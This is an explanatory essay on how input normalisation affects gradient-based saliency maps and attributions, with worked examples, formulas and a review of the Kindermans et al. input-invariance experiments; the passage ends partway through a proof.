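# Does input normalisation make gradient-based saliency maps more faithful?

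## The claim and the terms needed to test it

A saliency map gives each part of an input, usually each pixel or region of an image, a score for how much it mattered to a neural network's output. Software draws the scores as a heatmap, which can show a radiologist, for example, which patch of a brain scan most affected the network's diagnosis. Input normalisation shifts and rescales input values before they reach the network, for instance by dividing every pixel value by 255. Nearly all image classifiers use it, mainly because training is more stable when the inputs are small numbers of similar size.

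Papers that apply saliency maps, many of them in medical imaging, sometimes credit consistent input scaling with making the maps more interpretable or more trustworthy. This claim seems reasonable but is hard to test as stated. "Trustworthy" covers several properties, and a map can have some without the others. Rescaling can also happen at several points between the raw image and the finished heatmap.

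### Maps, attributions and baselines

The simplest saliency map is the input gradient. If $f_c(x)$ is the network's score for class $c$ on input $x$, then pixel $i$ gets the value

$$S_i(x)=\left|\frac{\partial f_c(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

which is the rate at which the class score changes as that one pixel changes slightly. A textbook, *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), describes a pixel with a large gradient as one where a small change would most change the prediction. *Explainable AI in medical imaging* uses the formula with the absolute value, as above; some other papers keep the sign.

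A gradient measures only how a network's output responds to very small changes around one input. Suppose a network gives a scan a near-maximum tumour score because of a bright ring. Making the ring slightly brighter barely changes the score, so the gradient is close to zero, even though erasing the ring would reverse the diagnosis. The survey *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* calls this saturation, and warns that gradients identify local sensitivities but do not necessarily explain a decision.

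An attribution states how much a feature contributed to the output, relative to a reference input called the baseline. *GRIPHIN*, a paper on predicting how strongly molecules bind, describes the baseline as the absence of a signal and uses an input of all zeros. Its method, integrated gradients, averages the gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies the average by the difference between the two. Gradient times input, which needs less computation, multiplies each feature's gradient by the feature's value, so its implicit baseline is zero. Many papers call every saliency map an attribution, but the narrower sense is more useful for questions about scale, because the baseline is itself an input and someone has to choose its values in the units used after normalisation.

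Grad-CAM uses the feature maps inside a convolutional network, which are small grids that each record where the network detected one learned pattern. It takes the maps from one layer, usually the last convolutional layer, and weights each map by the average gradient of the class score with respect to it. It then adds the weighted maps, keeps only the positive values, and enlarges the resulting coarse heatmap to the size of the image. Grad-CAM++, a variant common in medical papers, computes the weights from higher-order derivatives.

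### Three ways to scale an input

Most practitioners use one of three scalings. The last two columns of the table show how each scaling changes two pixels from a dataset with values from 0 to 255, a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 40.

| Scaling | Formula | Pixel of 200 | Pixel of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min–max | $x'=\dfrac{x-x_{\min}}{x_{\max}-x_{\min}}$ | 0.78 | 0 |
| Max–abs | $x'=\dfrac{x}{\max\lvert x\rvert}$ | 0.78 | 0 |
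| Z-score | $x'=\dfrac{x-\mu}{\sigma}$ | 2 | −3 |

Here $\mu$ is the mean and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. All three formulas subtract a constant (zero, for max–abs) and divide by another, so they change the unit of measurement and sometimes the zero point. Zero is the darkest value in the data after min–max scaling, but after z-scoring it is the mean, which is a mid-grey for these numbers. An all-zero baseline is therefore a black image under min–max scaling and a grey one under z-scoring.

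Researchers often apply one scaling after another. *Cross-crop generalization in multi-species leaf disease recognition* divides pixel values by 255, then z-scores them with the mean and standard deviation of ImageNet, the large photo collection on which many networks are first trained.

The source of the constants matters as much as the formula. They can be fixed in advance, like 255, or computed from the training set or from each image separately. If they are computed from each image, the same formula can map the same intensity to different values. For example, an intensity of 100 becomes 0.5 in a scan that runs from 0 to 200, and 0.4 in a scan that runs from 0 to 250. "Consistent scaling" can mean using the same formula for every image or using the same formula with the same constants, and papers do not always specify which.

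### The claim in applied papers

Filvantorkaman, Piri and colleagues (2025), in *Fusion-Based Brain Tumor Classification Using Deep Learning and Explainable AI*, trained two convolutional networks to distinguish three kinds of brain tumour, using MRI slices from a public set of 3,064 from 233 patients. They averaged the two networks' probabilities and explained the predictions with Grad-CAM++. Before training, they converted each slice to greyscale, resized it and min–max scaled it using its own minimum and maximum. They wrote that this strategy "ensured data consistency and interpretability, while maintaining fidelity to the clinical imaging context".

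The quoted sentence is about the whole pipeline. The paper gives a more ordinary reason for min–max scaling, which is that it steadies training and puts inputs in a comparable range. It links Grad-CAM++ instead to the decision to leave out filtering, augmentation and cropping in order to preserve the anatomy, although its next section describes augmenting the training images with rotations, brightness changes and adaptive contrast enhancement. "Fidelity" in the quoted sentence refers to how accurately the image represents the scan, not how accurately a heatmap represents the network.

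The study does not test the claim, because its results compare networks rather than preprocessing pipelines and include no unscaled run. The heatmaps did well on the study's chosen measures. In five example cases, they overlapped the radiologists' tumour outlines with Dice coefficients between 0.78 and 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match. Five radiologists gave them an average of 4.0 out of 5 for highlighting the expected region. Without an unscaled run for comparison, none of this performance can be attributed to the scaling.

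Reddy and Gopinath (2025), in *Advanced deep learning framework for soil texture classification*, come closer to a claim about the maps themselves. They credit preprocessing with better feature attribution and more consistent class activation maps, the family of heatmaps that includes Grad-CAM. But their preprocessing combines a Butterworth filter to remove fine-grained noise, a Box–Cox transformation to make the distribution of intensities less skewed, and extra training images made by rotating, flipping and shifting the originals. None of these steps is plain scaling. Box–Cox is a power transformation, so it changes the intensity scale nonlinearly, while the three formulas above only shift and rescale it. The study's ablation compares versions of the system by accuracy and F1, which measure the classifier's predictions rather than its maps. Even if the study had measured a gain in map consistency,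 that gain would be hard to attribute to any one step.

Ameen (2025), in *Explainable Mammogram Analysis with EfficientNetV2 and Grad-CAM++ for Robust Cancer Diagnosis*, trained networks on mammograms with and without preprocessing, which consisted in part of z-scoring with training-set statistics and local contrast enhancement. With preprocessing, the main network's accuracy rose from 92.50% to 99.85% on one dataset and by 7 to 8 points on two others. Because the preprocessing included contrast enhancement, the gains cannot be attributed to z-scoring alone. They are large gains in classification accuracy, but they are not evidence about heatmaps, and Ameen does not present them as such. The stated purpose of the z-scoring is stable training and consistent scaling across datasets.

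*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) preceded the applied papers and was more careful. It proposed normalisation as a way for some methods to pass one consistency test, but said that normalisation would not guarantee reliable attribution in general.

### Fidelity, stability and plausibility

Fidelity, often called faithfulness, is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computes. Researchers usually test it by overwriting the features that a map ranks highest and measuring how the output changes. Stability is whether similar inputs get similar maps. Plausibility is whether the map looks right to someone who knows the subject.

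A saliency map can easily be stable, plausible or faithful without being the other two. A method that returned the same central blob for every image would be perfectly stable but would not describe the model, and on brain scans the blob might sometimes look plausible. If a network has learned to recognise a hospital from a marker in the corner of its scans, a faithful map would highlight that corner. A radiologist would call the map wrong, although developers need to see it. Stability can also conflict with faithfulness. If two nearly identical inputs fall on either side of a sharp change in the model's behaviour, faithful maps of them have to differ.

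In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, a review of heatmaps and other explanations for tissue slides, Innani, You and colleagues (2026) list faithfulness to the model, stability across scanners and stains, and clinical plausibility as separate criteria. They also distinguish whether changing a highlighted region changes the prediction from whether the region makes sense to a pathologist. A model can pass one of these tests and fail the other. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* likewise notes that an anatomically sensible Grad-CAM heatmap may still represent the network's computation imperfectly.

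Stability across scanners is probably closest to what applied researchers mean when they praise consistent scaling. Heatmaps are stable in this sense if they agree when two machines record the same tissue at different brightness. This is a worthwhile goal, but two heatmaps can agree and both be wrong about the model.

Filvantorkaman and colleagues call the overlap between their brain-tumour heatmaps and radiologists' outlines "spatial fidelity", but in the terms used above it measures plausibility, because it compares a heatmap with a human drawing without testing the heatmap against the network's behaviour. If the network made its diagnosis partly from swollen tissue around the tumour, an accurate map would score lower for showing that tissue. So even if the study had included an unscaled run, these scores could not have settled whether scaling improves fidelity.

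### Four situations behind one claim

"Scaling improves the maps" can describe four different events, and evidence about one of them does not automatically carry over to the rest.

Some rescaling happens after the explanation has been computed, and changes neither the input nor the network. *Explainable AI in medical imaging* min–max scales each class activation map for display. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a benchmark of explanation methods on 1,000 images, takes absolute values and min–max scales the maps before scoring them, so that the scores reflect where relevance lies and not how large it is. It remains an open question which comparisons are still valid after rescaling. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* raises this question for displays that give every map its own colour scale, where the strongest pixel in each map has the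 same shade even if one map's values are far larger than another's. It favours one common scale for the whole set.

Most applied papers instead choose a scaling and then train a network on the scaled data. A different scaling leads to different weights, so if the maps also differ, that may be because each describes a different network. This leaves two questions: whether the network trained on scaled data relies on better evidence, and whether its map describes it more accurately. *Digital pathology of the living brain*, a study of ADHD diagnosis from brain scans, shows why the evidence might change. Raw intensities differ by a factor of two to five between scanner sites, and the paper argues that without normalisation a model learns to recognise the site instead of the disorder. Normalisation may not fully solve this problem. The study z-scored each subject's data, but it still considers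 its 98.7% accuracy within a cohort to be consistent with the model having learned site-related artefacts.

These experiments need a control, because retraining alters the maps even when the data stay the same. *Signal or noise?* compared maps from electrocardiogram classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. The average correlation between maps was 0.82 for SmoothGrad, which *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024) defines as the average of gradient maps over noisy copies of the input, and 0.29 for Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Grad-CAM with a pixel-level map. A difference between the maps of one scaled and one unscaled model could therefore easily be noise from the starting weights. *Image Preprocessing and Optimizer Sensitivity* (2026) has roughly the right design for the question, with one fixed architecture, two preprocessing pipelines, five-fold cross-validation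 and Grad-CAM. However, its pipelines differ in filters such as blurring and thresholding, not in scaling.

A third possibility is a scaling mistake. A network trained on pixels between 0 and 1 will accept pixels between 0 and 255 without an error. Its weights are the same, but the inputs are now far outside the range it was trained on, and its outputs may change completely. If correcting the scale improves the heatmaps, the improvement comes from fixing a bug. A map could in principle describe very accurately what a network did with a malformed input, so the question is which prediction the map ought to explain. *Evaluation of vision transformers and vision foundation models for sperm morphology analysis* avoids such a mismatch by giving each pretrained network preprocessing compatible with its required input format. The distinction between a scaling mistake and retraining can be unclear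 in real projects. Filvantorkaman and colleagues started from networks pretrained on ImageNet and kept most of their layers frozen in the early rounds of training, but their preprocessing section describes min–max scaling without mentioning the scaling used in pretraining.

The effect of normalisation on saliency maps is easiest to isolate when the model's behaviour stays fixed. Suppose every pixel is divided by 255 and the weights in the network's first layer are multiplied by 255. The two factors cancel, so the output is unchanged. The first layer's bias terms can absorb a shift of the zero point in a similar way, though image borders need some care because many networks pad them with zeros. The adjusted network is equivalent to the original, in that it gives the same output for the same picture and only the numbers encoding the picture differ. If its saliency map differs, the cause must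 be the explanation method, because the model's behaviour has not changed. The question is then whether the map does change and, if so, whether either version describes the model better than the other.

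## How a fixed rescaling changes raw gradient maps

Rescaling the input changes a raw gradient map even when the network's behaviour stays fixed, and the chain rule gives the exact amount. Suppose a pipeline rescales each feature with constants chosen in advance:

$$x'_i=\frac{x_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

The equivalent network $g$, for which $g(x')=f(x)$, uses the first-layer weight $\sigma_i w_i$ in place of $w_i$ and adds $\sum_i w_i\mu_i$ to the bias. Since $x_i=\sigma_i x'_i+\mu_i$,

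$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial x'_i}=\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\cdot\frac{dx_i}{dx'_i}=\sigma_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

Dividing feature $i$ by $\sigma_i$ makes its gradient $\sigma_i$ times as large, because one step on the new scale covers $\sigma_i$ steps on the old one and so moves the output $\sigma_i$ times as far. Subtracting $\mu_i$ has no effect on the gradient, because the derivative of a constant is zero. This rule holds only when $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are fixed. If a pipeline computes them from each image, they depend on the pixels too, and the derivative gains extra terms.

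The same factor appears when two programs differentiate the same network at different points. If normalisation is the network's first layer, software that differentiates with respect to the raw pixels returns the raw gradient, while software that differentiates with respect to the normalised pixels returns $\sigma_i$ times that gradient. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists "implementation invariance" among the properties an attribution method should have, meaning that two models which compute the same function should get the same scores for the same input. Gradients meet this requirement as long as the software differentiates both models with respect to the same variables.

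### Pixels, colours and satellite bands

Dividing every pixel by 255 makes every gradient 255 times as large. The gradients keep their relative sizes, so a heatmap scaled by its own maximum looks identical. Only uses that depend on absolute size, such as a fixed threshold for a "large" gradient, need adjusting.

The usual preprocessing for ImageNet networks scales each colour channel slightly differently. PyTorch, a widely used deep-learning library, specifies that images for its pretrained models be scaled to between 0 and 1, then normalised with standard deviations of 0.229 for red, 0.224 for green and 0.225 for blue. Compared with the gradients for the 0-to-1 image, red therefore gains about 2% relative to green. The classic saliency map, as Wang and colleagues describe it, scores each pixel by the largest absolute gradient among its three colour channels. Normalisation multiplies that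 score by between 0.224 and 0.229, so two pixels can swap ranks only if their scores were already within about 2% of each other, a difference too small to see in a heatmap.

In satellite images, however, the bands can have very different spreads. TorchGeo, a software library for satellite data, lists standard deviations for the 13 bands of the EuroSAT image set that range from 4.78 for band B10 to 1,231.6 for band B8A. Z-scoring with these constants raises the B8A gradients by a factor of 258 relative to the B10 gradients. A map that takes the largest gradient across the bands could then show mostly B8A where it had shown mostly B10, even though the network computes the same function.

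Scaling can also alter the spatial pattern if a pipeline z-scores each pixel position separately. The corners of brain scans are black in nearly every image, so their standard deviations are tiny, which shrinks the equivalent network's gradients there. If the network recognises a hospital by a marker in the corner of a few scans, the corner might be bright in the raw map but almost dark in the rescaled one.

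### A ranking that reverses

A model with two inputs is enough to show what is going on. Suppose it predicts a household's weekly spending on cold drinks, in dollars, from the outdoor temperature $T$ in degrees Celsius and the household's yearly income $I$ in dollars:

$$f=0.5\,T+0.0001\,I$$

In the data, temperature has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 5, and income has a mean of 50,000 and a standard deviation of 40,000. For a household with $T=21$ and $I=60{,}000$, the model predicts $16.50. Z-scoring the inputs gives the equivalent model $g=2.5\,T'+4.0\,I'+15$, which also predicts $16.50.

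| Feature | Value | Standard deviation | Raw gradient | Gradient after z-scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 21 | 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Income | 60,000 | 40,000 | 0.0001 | 4.0 |

The raw gradient for temperature is 5,000 times the one for income, but after z-scoring, the gradient for income is larger. Raw gradients give the effect per unit, which is 50 cents per degree and a hundredth of a cent per dollar of income. Z-scored gradients give the effect per standard deviation, which is $2.50 for temperature (five degrees) and $4.00 for income ($40,000). The effect per degree is useful to a shopkeeper who wants to know what a warmer day will do to the prediction, while the effect per standard deviation shows which input typically moves the prediction more.

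Neither ranking is more faithful, because all four gradients are exact derivatives of the same function. A test that changed each input by one unit would favour the raw ranking, and one that changed each input by one standard deviation would favour the rescaled ranking. The result would therefore depend on the step size, not on how well either map describes the model.

The raw ranking depends on the units chosen by whoever recorded the data, so it isn't neutral even though nobody has processed the data yet. If the same incomes were in tens of thousands of dollars, the raw gradient for income would be 1.0 and income would rank first without any normalisation. Gelman (2007), in *Scaling regression inputs by dividing by two standard deviations*, gives a real example, regressing the logarithm of men's earnings on their height. The slope is 0.024 with height in inches, 0.00096 in millimetres and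 1,549 in miles.

Because the toy model is linear, the effect per standard deviation is easy to read from the scaled gradient. In a neural network, treating the scaled gradient as the effect of a full standard deviation is an extrapolation, and it fails for saturated features such as the bright ring in the tumour example. Qian and Mahdi (2020) similarly warn in *Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences* that derivative-based measures in general are informative mainly when a model is linear.

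### The case for scaling, and the loss of units

The argument for scaling is that it makes gradients comparable when features have different units. Qian and Mahdi write the general sensitivity index as $\gamma_i\,\partial Y/\partial X_i$, where $Y$ is the model's output and $\gamma_i$ is a factor the analyst chooses. With $\gamma_i=1$ the index is the raw gradient, which they recommend for inputs with the same units and similar typical values and variances. For other inputs, they describe two choices of $\gamma_i$. The first is the ratio of the input's standard deviation to the output's, which gives the same feature ranking as z-scoring. The second is the ratio of a reference input value to a reference output value, which makes the index close to gradient times input. Unlike the raw gradient, this index depends on where zero lies.

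By this standard, tables of patient data usually need scaling to make their features comparable, while photographs hardly do, because all their pixels share a unit and a range. In *Feature-Function Curvature Analysis*, Najafi, Luo and Liu (2025) describe features by both first and second derivatives, and they z-score the inputs for the analysis only, without changing the trained weights. This is legitimate if the computation converts the values back before they enter the network, or equivalently multiplies the raw derivatives by the right factors. Scaling matters even more for second derivatives, because it multiplies a feature's own curvature by $\sigma_i^2$. In the drinks example, income's standard deviation is 8,000 times temperature's, so z-scoring would multiply the ratio of income's curvature to temperature's by 64 million.

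Najafi and colleagues then replace each value with its rank, on a scale from 0 to 1, which is no longer a fixed rescaling. The gradient with respect to the rank equals the raw gradient divided by the density of the data at that point, so it becomes larger where examples are rare.

Gelman recommends scaling as a routine default for regression, and one of his examples contains a reversal like the one above. In a model of Americans' party identification, the coefficient for being black was −0.98 and the coefficient for parents' party was 0.49. After he divided the numeric inputs by two standard deviations, the coefficient for parents' party rose to 1.66. The coefficient for being black stayed at −0.98 because he only centred yes/no variables. The model explained 49% of the variance either way. He uses two standard deviations because an evenly split yes/no variable has a standard deviation of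 0.5, so going from no to yes is a change of two standard deviations. Dividing by two standard deviations instead of one can also change rankings. In the drinks model, a yes/no feature with a gradient of 3.0 would rank between temperature and income under ordinary z-scoring, but below both under Gelman's version.

The obvious drawback is that scaled gradients no longer have familiar units. Salih (2024), in *Common Steps in Machine Learning Might Hinder The Explainability Aims in Medicine*, argues that a patient or clinician needs to know how much one more kilogram of weight raises the risk of cardiovascular disease, or how an hour less sleep changes the risk of dementia. A score per standard deviation gives neither of these effects. Salih and Wang (2024), in *Are Linear Regression Models White Box and Interpretable?*, make the same complaint about linear models, where a raw coefficient is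 the effect of one unit. After scaling, they write, the coefficients are useful only for comparison with one another.

This is a good objection to publishing scaled scores alone, but less is lost than it implies. With fixed constants, anyone who has the standard deviations can divide by them to recover the raw gradients. For example, 4.0 divided by 40,000 is 0.0001 again. Salih suggests developing methods that return normalised features to their original units, and for gradients this takes one division. Gelman recommends standardised coefficients as an addition to the originals.

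A more serious problem is that the standard deviation describes the data, not the model. University of Virginia Library's *The Shortcomings of Standardized Regression Coefficients* demonstrates this with simulations. In one, a one-unit increase in $x$ raised the outcome by 2.0 in both populations, but the standard deviation of $x$ was 5 in one population and 9 in the other. Multiplying by the standard deviation turns the same effect into about 10 and 18. In another simulation, the true effects were 1.0 and 2.0 and the standard deviations were 9 and 4. The scaled effects are about 9 and 8, so the weaker relationship looks stronger. Larger samples made the misleading estimates more precise but did not correct them.

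A gradient map changes in the same way if the scaling constants come from a different population. Suppose an analyst explains the unchanged drinks model using constants from a town where incomes have a standard deviation of 20,000. The z-scored gradient for income falls from 4.0 to 2.0, and temperature ranks first again. Two hospitals that share a network but compute their own constants could therefore get different maps for the same patient, even if each adjusts the network correctly. "Consistent scaling" would prevent this if it meant using the same constants everywhere. The maps would then be more stable, but neither more nor less faithful to the network.

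### SmoothGrad's noise level

SmoothGrad averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the input, and the noise brings in a dependence on scale that the chain rule does not remove automatically. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, proposed the method because gradients can fluctuate sharply between images that look the same. They moved from one image to a copy with imperceptible noise and found that a single pixel's gradients changed significantly along the way, although the network classified every intermediate image correctly. Their remedy was to average:

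$$\hat S(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\nabla f(x+\varepsilon_k),\qquad \varepsilon_k\sim\mathcal N(0,s^2)$$

Here $n$ is the number of noisy copies and $s$ is the standard deviation of the noise. With many copies, the result approaches the gradient of a blurred version of $f$, and $s$ sets the amount of blur.

Noise of size $s$ on the rescaled input $x'_i$ is the same as noise of size $\sigma_i s$ on the raw input $x_i$. To get the same map up to the factor $\sigma_i$, an analyst therefore has to divide the raw noise size by $\sigma_i$ too. For example, noise of 25.5 on pixels from 0 to 255 corresponds to 0.1 on pixels from 0 to 1. Noise of 25.5 on the rescaled pixels would make the image unrecognisable. The map would then describe the network's average sensitivity over a much larger neighbourhood, and its pattern could change as well as its overall size.

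Smilkov and colleagues avoided this by stating the noise as a fraction of the input range, $s/(x_{\max}-x_{\min})$. They found that 10–20% noise gave the best balance between sharpness and structure, and saw little change beyond 50 copies. They judged this by eye because there was no ground truth. They also acknowledged that the speckle in raw gradient maps might faithfully reflect the network.

Software does not always follow the relative rule. innsight's *SmoothGrad* multiplies a chosen noise level by the data's range. Captum's *NoiseTunnel* adds noise with a default standard deviation of 1.0, whatever the input scale, and DEEL-AI's explanation library uses a default of 0.2. The table converts these two defaults into percentages of the input range. *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the range for ImageNet-normalised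 pixels as −2.12 to 2.64.

| Input scale | Width of range | Captum default (1.0) | DEEL-AI default (0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 255 | 255 | 0.4% | 0.08% |
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 100% | 20% |
| ImageNet-normalised | 4.76 | 21% | 4.2% |

Each default suits one input scale. A researcher who switches from ImageNet normalisation to plain 0-to-1 pixels without changing Captum's setting raises the noise almost fivefold relative to the pixel range, and could easily mistake the effect of the extra noise on the maps for an effect of normalisation. Bacha and George (2025) avoid this problem in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* by setting the noise to 10% of the normalised pixel range, with 50 copies per image.

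Matching the noise to the pixel range keeps the perturbation the same after rescaling, but does not make it a good perturbation. Zhou and colleagues applied the 20% setting to 1,000 ImageNet images and found that 12.62% of the noisy pixel values fell outside the range that real images can have. This percentage is the same in any units, provided the noise and the limits are rescaled together. With Captum's default noise on 0-to-1 pixels, between 62% and 66% of values would fall outside the range, depending on the pixel's brightness. Their alternative, AdaptGrad, sets each pixel's noise according to its distance from the nearer limit, so a nearly black pixel gets almost none. On VGG16, a standard image classifier, AdaptGrad scored 0.5608 for sparseness, compared with 0.5334 for SmoothGrad. Sparseness measures how easy a map is to read, so the higher score does not show that AdaptGrad's maps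 are more accurate.

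## How moving the zero point changes attributions

Subtracting a constant from the input leaves raw gradients unchanged, but it can change an attribution completely, because several common methods use an all-zero baseline and the shift changes what zero represents. The debate about normalisation and the reliability of saliency maps largely goes back to this effect, which Pieter-Jan Kindermans, Sara Hooker and six colleagues at Google and the Technical University of Berlin described in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*. The paper appeared at a workshop of the machine-learning conference NIPS in 2017, and a chapter with the same title and authors followed in a Springer book in 2019.

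### Two networks with the same behaviour

The 2017 version uses MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Kindermans and colleagues trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. They then subtracted 1 from every pixel, so the values ran from −1 to 0, and built a second network for the shifted images.

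They did not train the second network. They copied the weights of the first and corrected the biases in its first layer. If a shift adds a constant vector $m$ to every image, and a first-layer neuron has weights $w$ and bias $b_1$, the corrected bias is

$$b_2=b_1-w^\top m$$

so that

$$w^\top(x+m)+b_2=w^\top x+b_1$$

Every neuron in the first layer then has the same activation in both networks, and so does every neuron after it. Both networks were 98.3% accurate, and their weights are identical because the data only shifted. The paper calls the network convolutional in one sentence and describes a fully connected one in the next. A fully connected network suits the test better because it has no zero padding, which would stop the activations from matching at the image borders.

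Kindermans and colleagues compared the maps for the two networks to test what they call input invariance, the requirement that a saliency method match the model's sensitivity to transformations of the input. If a transformation does not change the model's behaviour, it should not change the map.

Raw gradients passed the test, as the chain rule predicts. Guided backpropagation and PatternNet also passed. Guided backpropagation computes gradients but discards negative signals at each ReLU on the way back, and PatternNet uses patterns estimated from the data in place of the weights. Kindermans and colleagues explain that these methods depend only on weights or patterns, which the two networks share. They add that the methods would fail for networks with different weights, even if the predictions were identical. Guided backpropagation can fail in this way, but the claim is too strong for raw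 gradients, which depend only on the function a network computes.

Gradient times input failed. Its score for pixel $i$ is

$$\mathrm{GI}_i(x)=x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

and the shift changes the first factor but not the second. On MNIST this reverses which pixels can have a score at all. In the first coding, black background pixels are 0, so they always score zero, and only the strokes of the digit can light up. In the second coding, fully white strokes are 0 and score zero, while each black pixel scores minus its gradient.

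For integrated gradients, the result depended on the baseline. With $r$ as the baseline, the formula is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x,r)=(x_i-r_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(r+t\,(x-r)\bigr)\,dt$$

where $t$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In practice, software replaces the integral with a sum over points on the line. The attributions add up to $f(x)-f(r)$, a property called completeness, so they account for the whole difference between the two outputs.

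Integrated gradients gave the two networks different maps when the baseline was all zeros, but identical maps when it was a "black image", which Kindermans and colleagues defined as a uniform image of the lowest pixel value in the dataset. That value is 0 in the first coding and −1 in the second, so the black image shifts with the data and the difference $x-r$ stays the same.

Layer-wise relevance propagation also failed. It starts from the output score and passes it back through the network, dividing each neuron's share among its inputs in proportion to weight times input:

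$$\frac{w_i x_i}{w^\top x}$$

The shift changes these proportions in the first layer. Kindermans and colleagues treat this method as a case of deep Taylor decomposition with zero as the reference point. PatternAttribution, another form of deep Taylor decomposition, passed the test because it derives its reference point from the covariance between the inputs and each neuron's output, and adding a constant to the data does not change that covariance.

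SmoothGrad passed or failed along with the method whose maps it averaged. This is expected because averaging maps cannot remove an error they all share.

### A checkerboard and a hand-drawn cat

The black image passes because the shift is the same for every pixel. Kindermans and colleagues next added a checkerboard to every image and corrected the biases as before. The black baseline, set to the lowest pixel value, is still uniform after this shift, so it no longer moves with the data. Integrated gradients now failed with every baseline they tried. Gradient times input and layer-wise relevance propagation also failed, and the checkerboard appeared in the heatmaps. PatternAttribution still passed.

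Their last experiment worked backwards from a heatmap they wanted to produce. They drew a cat by hand, used it as the target map $\hat s$, and solved for the shift that would make gradient times input return it for one chosen digit:

$$m_i=\frac{\hat s_i}{\partial f/\partial x_i}-x_i$$

Adding the shift $m_i$ to $x_i$ and multiplying by the gradient gives exactly $\hat s_i$. The shift was limited to between −0.3 and 0.3 so that the digit stayed visible. Without the limit, according to the paper, the heatmap would have shown only the cat. Even with it, a cat was visible in the maps from gradient times input, layer-wise relevance propagation, and integrated gradients with either the zero or the black baseline, although the network's predictions had not changed. PatternAttribution was again unaffected.

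A person looking at the heatmap would notice a cat, but Kindermans and colleagues worried more about audio and language models, where maps are hard to inspect by eye and a similar distortion, deliberate or accidental, might go unnoticed.

They discuss normalisation as a defence only briefly. They write that many of the methods would still pass if someone normalised the data before attribution "in a manner that counters this exact transformation". They do not consider this a systematic solution, because it would not counter other transformations.

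Whether normalisation undoes a shift depends on how its constants are computed. Subtracting each pixel's training-set mean undoes any shift that is the same for every image, including the cat, because the mean image now contains the cat as well. Subtracting one overall mean undoes the shift from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] but leaves the pattern of the checkerboard or the cat in place. The most common forms of "consistent scaling" would not have removed the cat either. The usual ImageNet preprocessing subtracts one mean per colour channel, which leaves the pattern in place even if someone recomputes the means on the shifted data, and dividing by 255 undoes no shift at all.

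When normalisation does undo the shift, it only ensures that two codings of the same image produce the same map. This makes the map more stable but is weak evidence that it is faithful, because a method that returned the same central blob for every image would also pass all of these tests.

### What zero means in the drinks example

In the model of household spending on cold drinks, z-scoring the inputs reverses the ranking of temperature and income. For the household with a temperature of 21 °C and an income of $60,000, gradient times input on the raw values gives 0.5 × 21 = 10.5 for temperature and 0.0001 × 60,000 = 6.0 for income. After z-scoring, the household's values are 0.2 and 0.25, and the scores are 2.5 × 0.2 = 0.5 for temperature and 4.0 × 0.25 = 1.0 for income. The model predicts $16.50 in both cases.

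The raw scores compare the household with one that has no income and lives at 0 °C. The scores from z-scored inputs compare it with the average household, because zero is the average in those units. The model is linear, so gradient times input and integrated gradients from zero agree, and either comparison is easy to calculate in either set of units.

| Comparison | Baseline in raw units | Baseline after z-scoring | Temperature | Income | Sum |
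|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No income, 0 °C | (0, 0) | (−4, −1.25) | 10.5 | 6.0 | 16.5 |
| Average household | (20, 50,000) | (0, 0) | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

Each row is correct in both units. The first explains why the prediction is $16.50 rather than zero, and the second explains why it is $1.50 above the $15.00 that the model predicts for an average household. A shopkeeper might want either explanation. Z-scoring only changes which one an analyst gets if they leave the baseline at zero.

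Shifting the inputs can change gradient times input, but rescaling them does not. Dividing a feature by $\sigma_i$ multiplies its gradient by $\sigma_i$, so the product stays the same. Dividing pixels by 255 therefore leaves gradient times input unchanged, while subtracting the ImageNet means can change it a great deal. Raw gradients, by contrast, depend on the scale of the inputs but are unaffected by shifts.

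*Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (Singla, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) writes the class scores of a deep ReLU network around any one input as $W^\top x+b$. Gradient times input divides up $W^\top x$ and ignores $b$, which combines the effects of all the network's biases. Shifting the inputs moves part of the score from one term to the other, just as z-scoring moved $15.00 from the features to the constant in the drinks model.

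### Affine scale invariance

Six years before the MNIST experiments, Sun and Sundararajan (2011) discussed a directly relevant property, affine scale invariance, in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*. They took it from economics, where theorists study how to divide a joint cost among the people who caused it. It requires that attributions stay the same when a feature's unit and zero point change, provided the model, the input and the baseline all change together. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, say in plain terms that the zero point and units of a feature should not determine its attribution.

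Integrated gradients have this property, and the proof is short. Convert the input and the baseline with the same constants,

$$x'_i=\frac{x_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i},\qquad r'_i=\frac{r_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

and let $g$ be the equivalent network, so that $g(x')=f(x)$. Then:

1. The difference from the baseline becomes $x'_i-r'_i=(x_i-r_i)/\sigma_i$, because the two copies of $\mu_i$ cancel.
2. The point a fraction $t$ of the way from $r'$ to $x'$ is the converted version of the point a fraction $t$ of the way from $r$ to $x$. Both networks therefore process the same series of images.
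3. At each of those points, the gradient of $g$ is $\sigma_i$ times the gradient of $f$, by the chain rule.

Multiplying the difference by the average gradient gives

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x',r';g)=\frac{x_i-r_i}{\sigma_i}\int_0^1\sigma_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(r+t\,(x-r)\bigr)\,dt=\mathrm{IG}_i(x,r;f)$$

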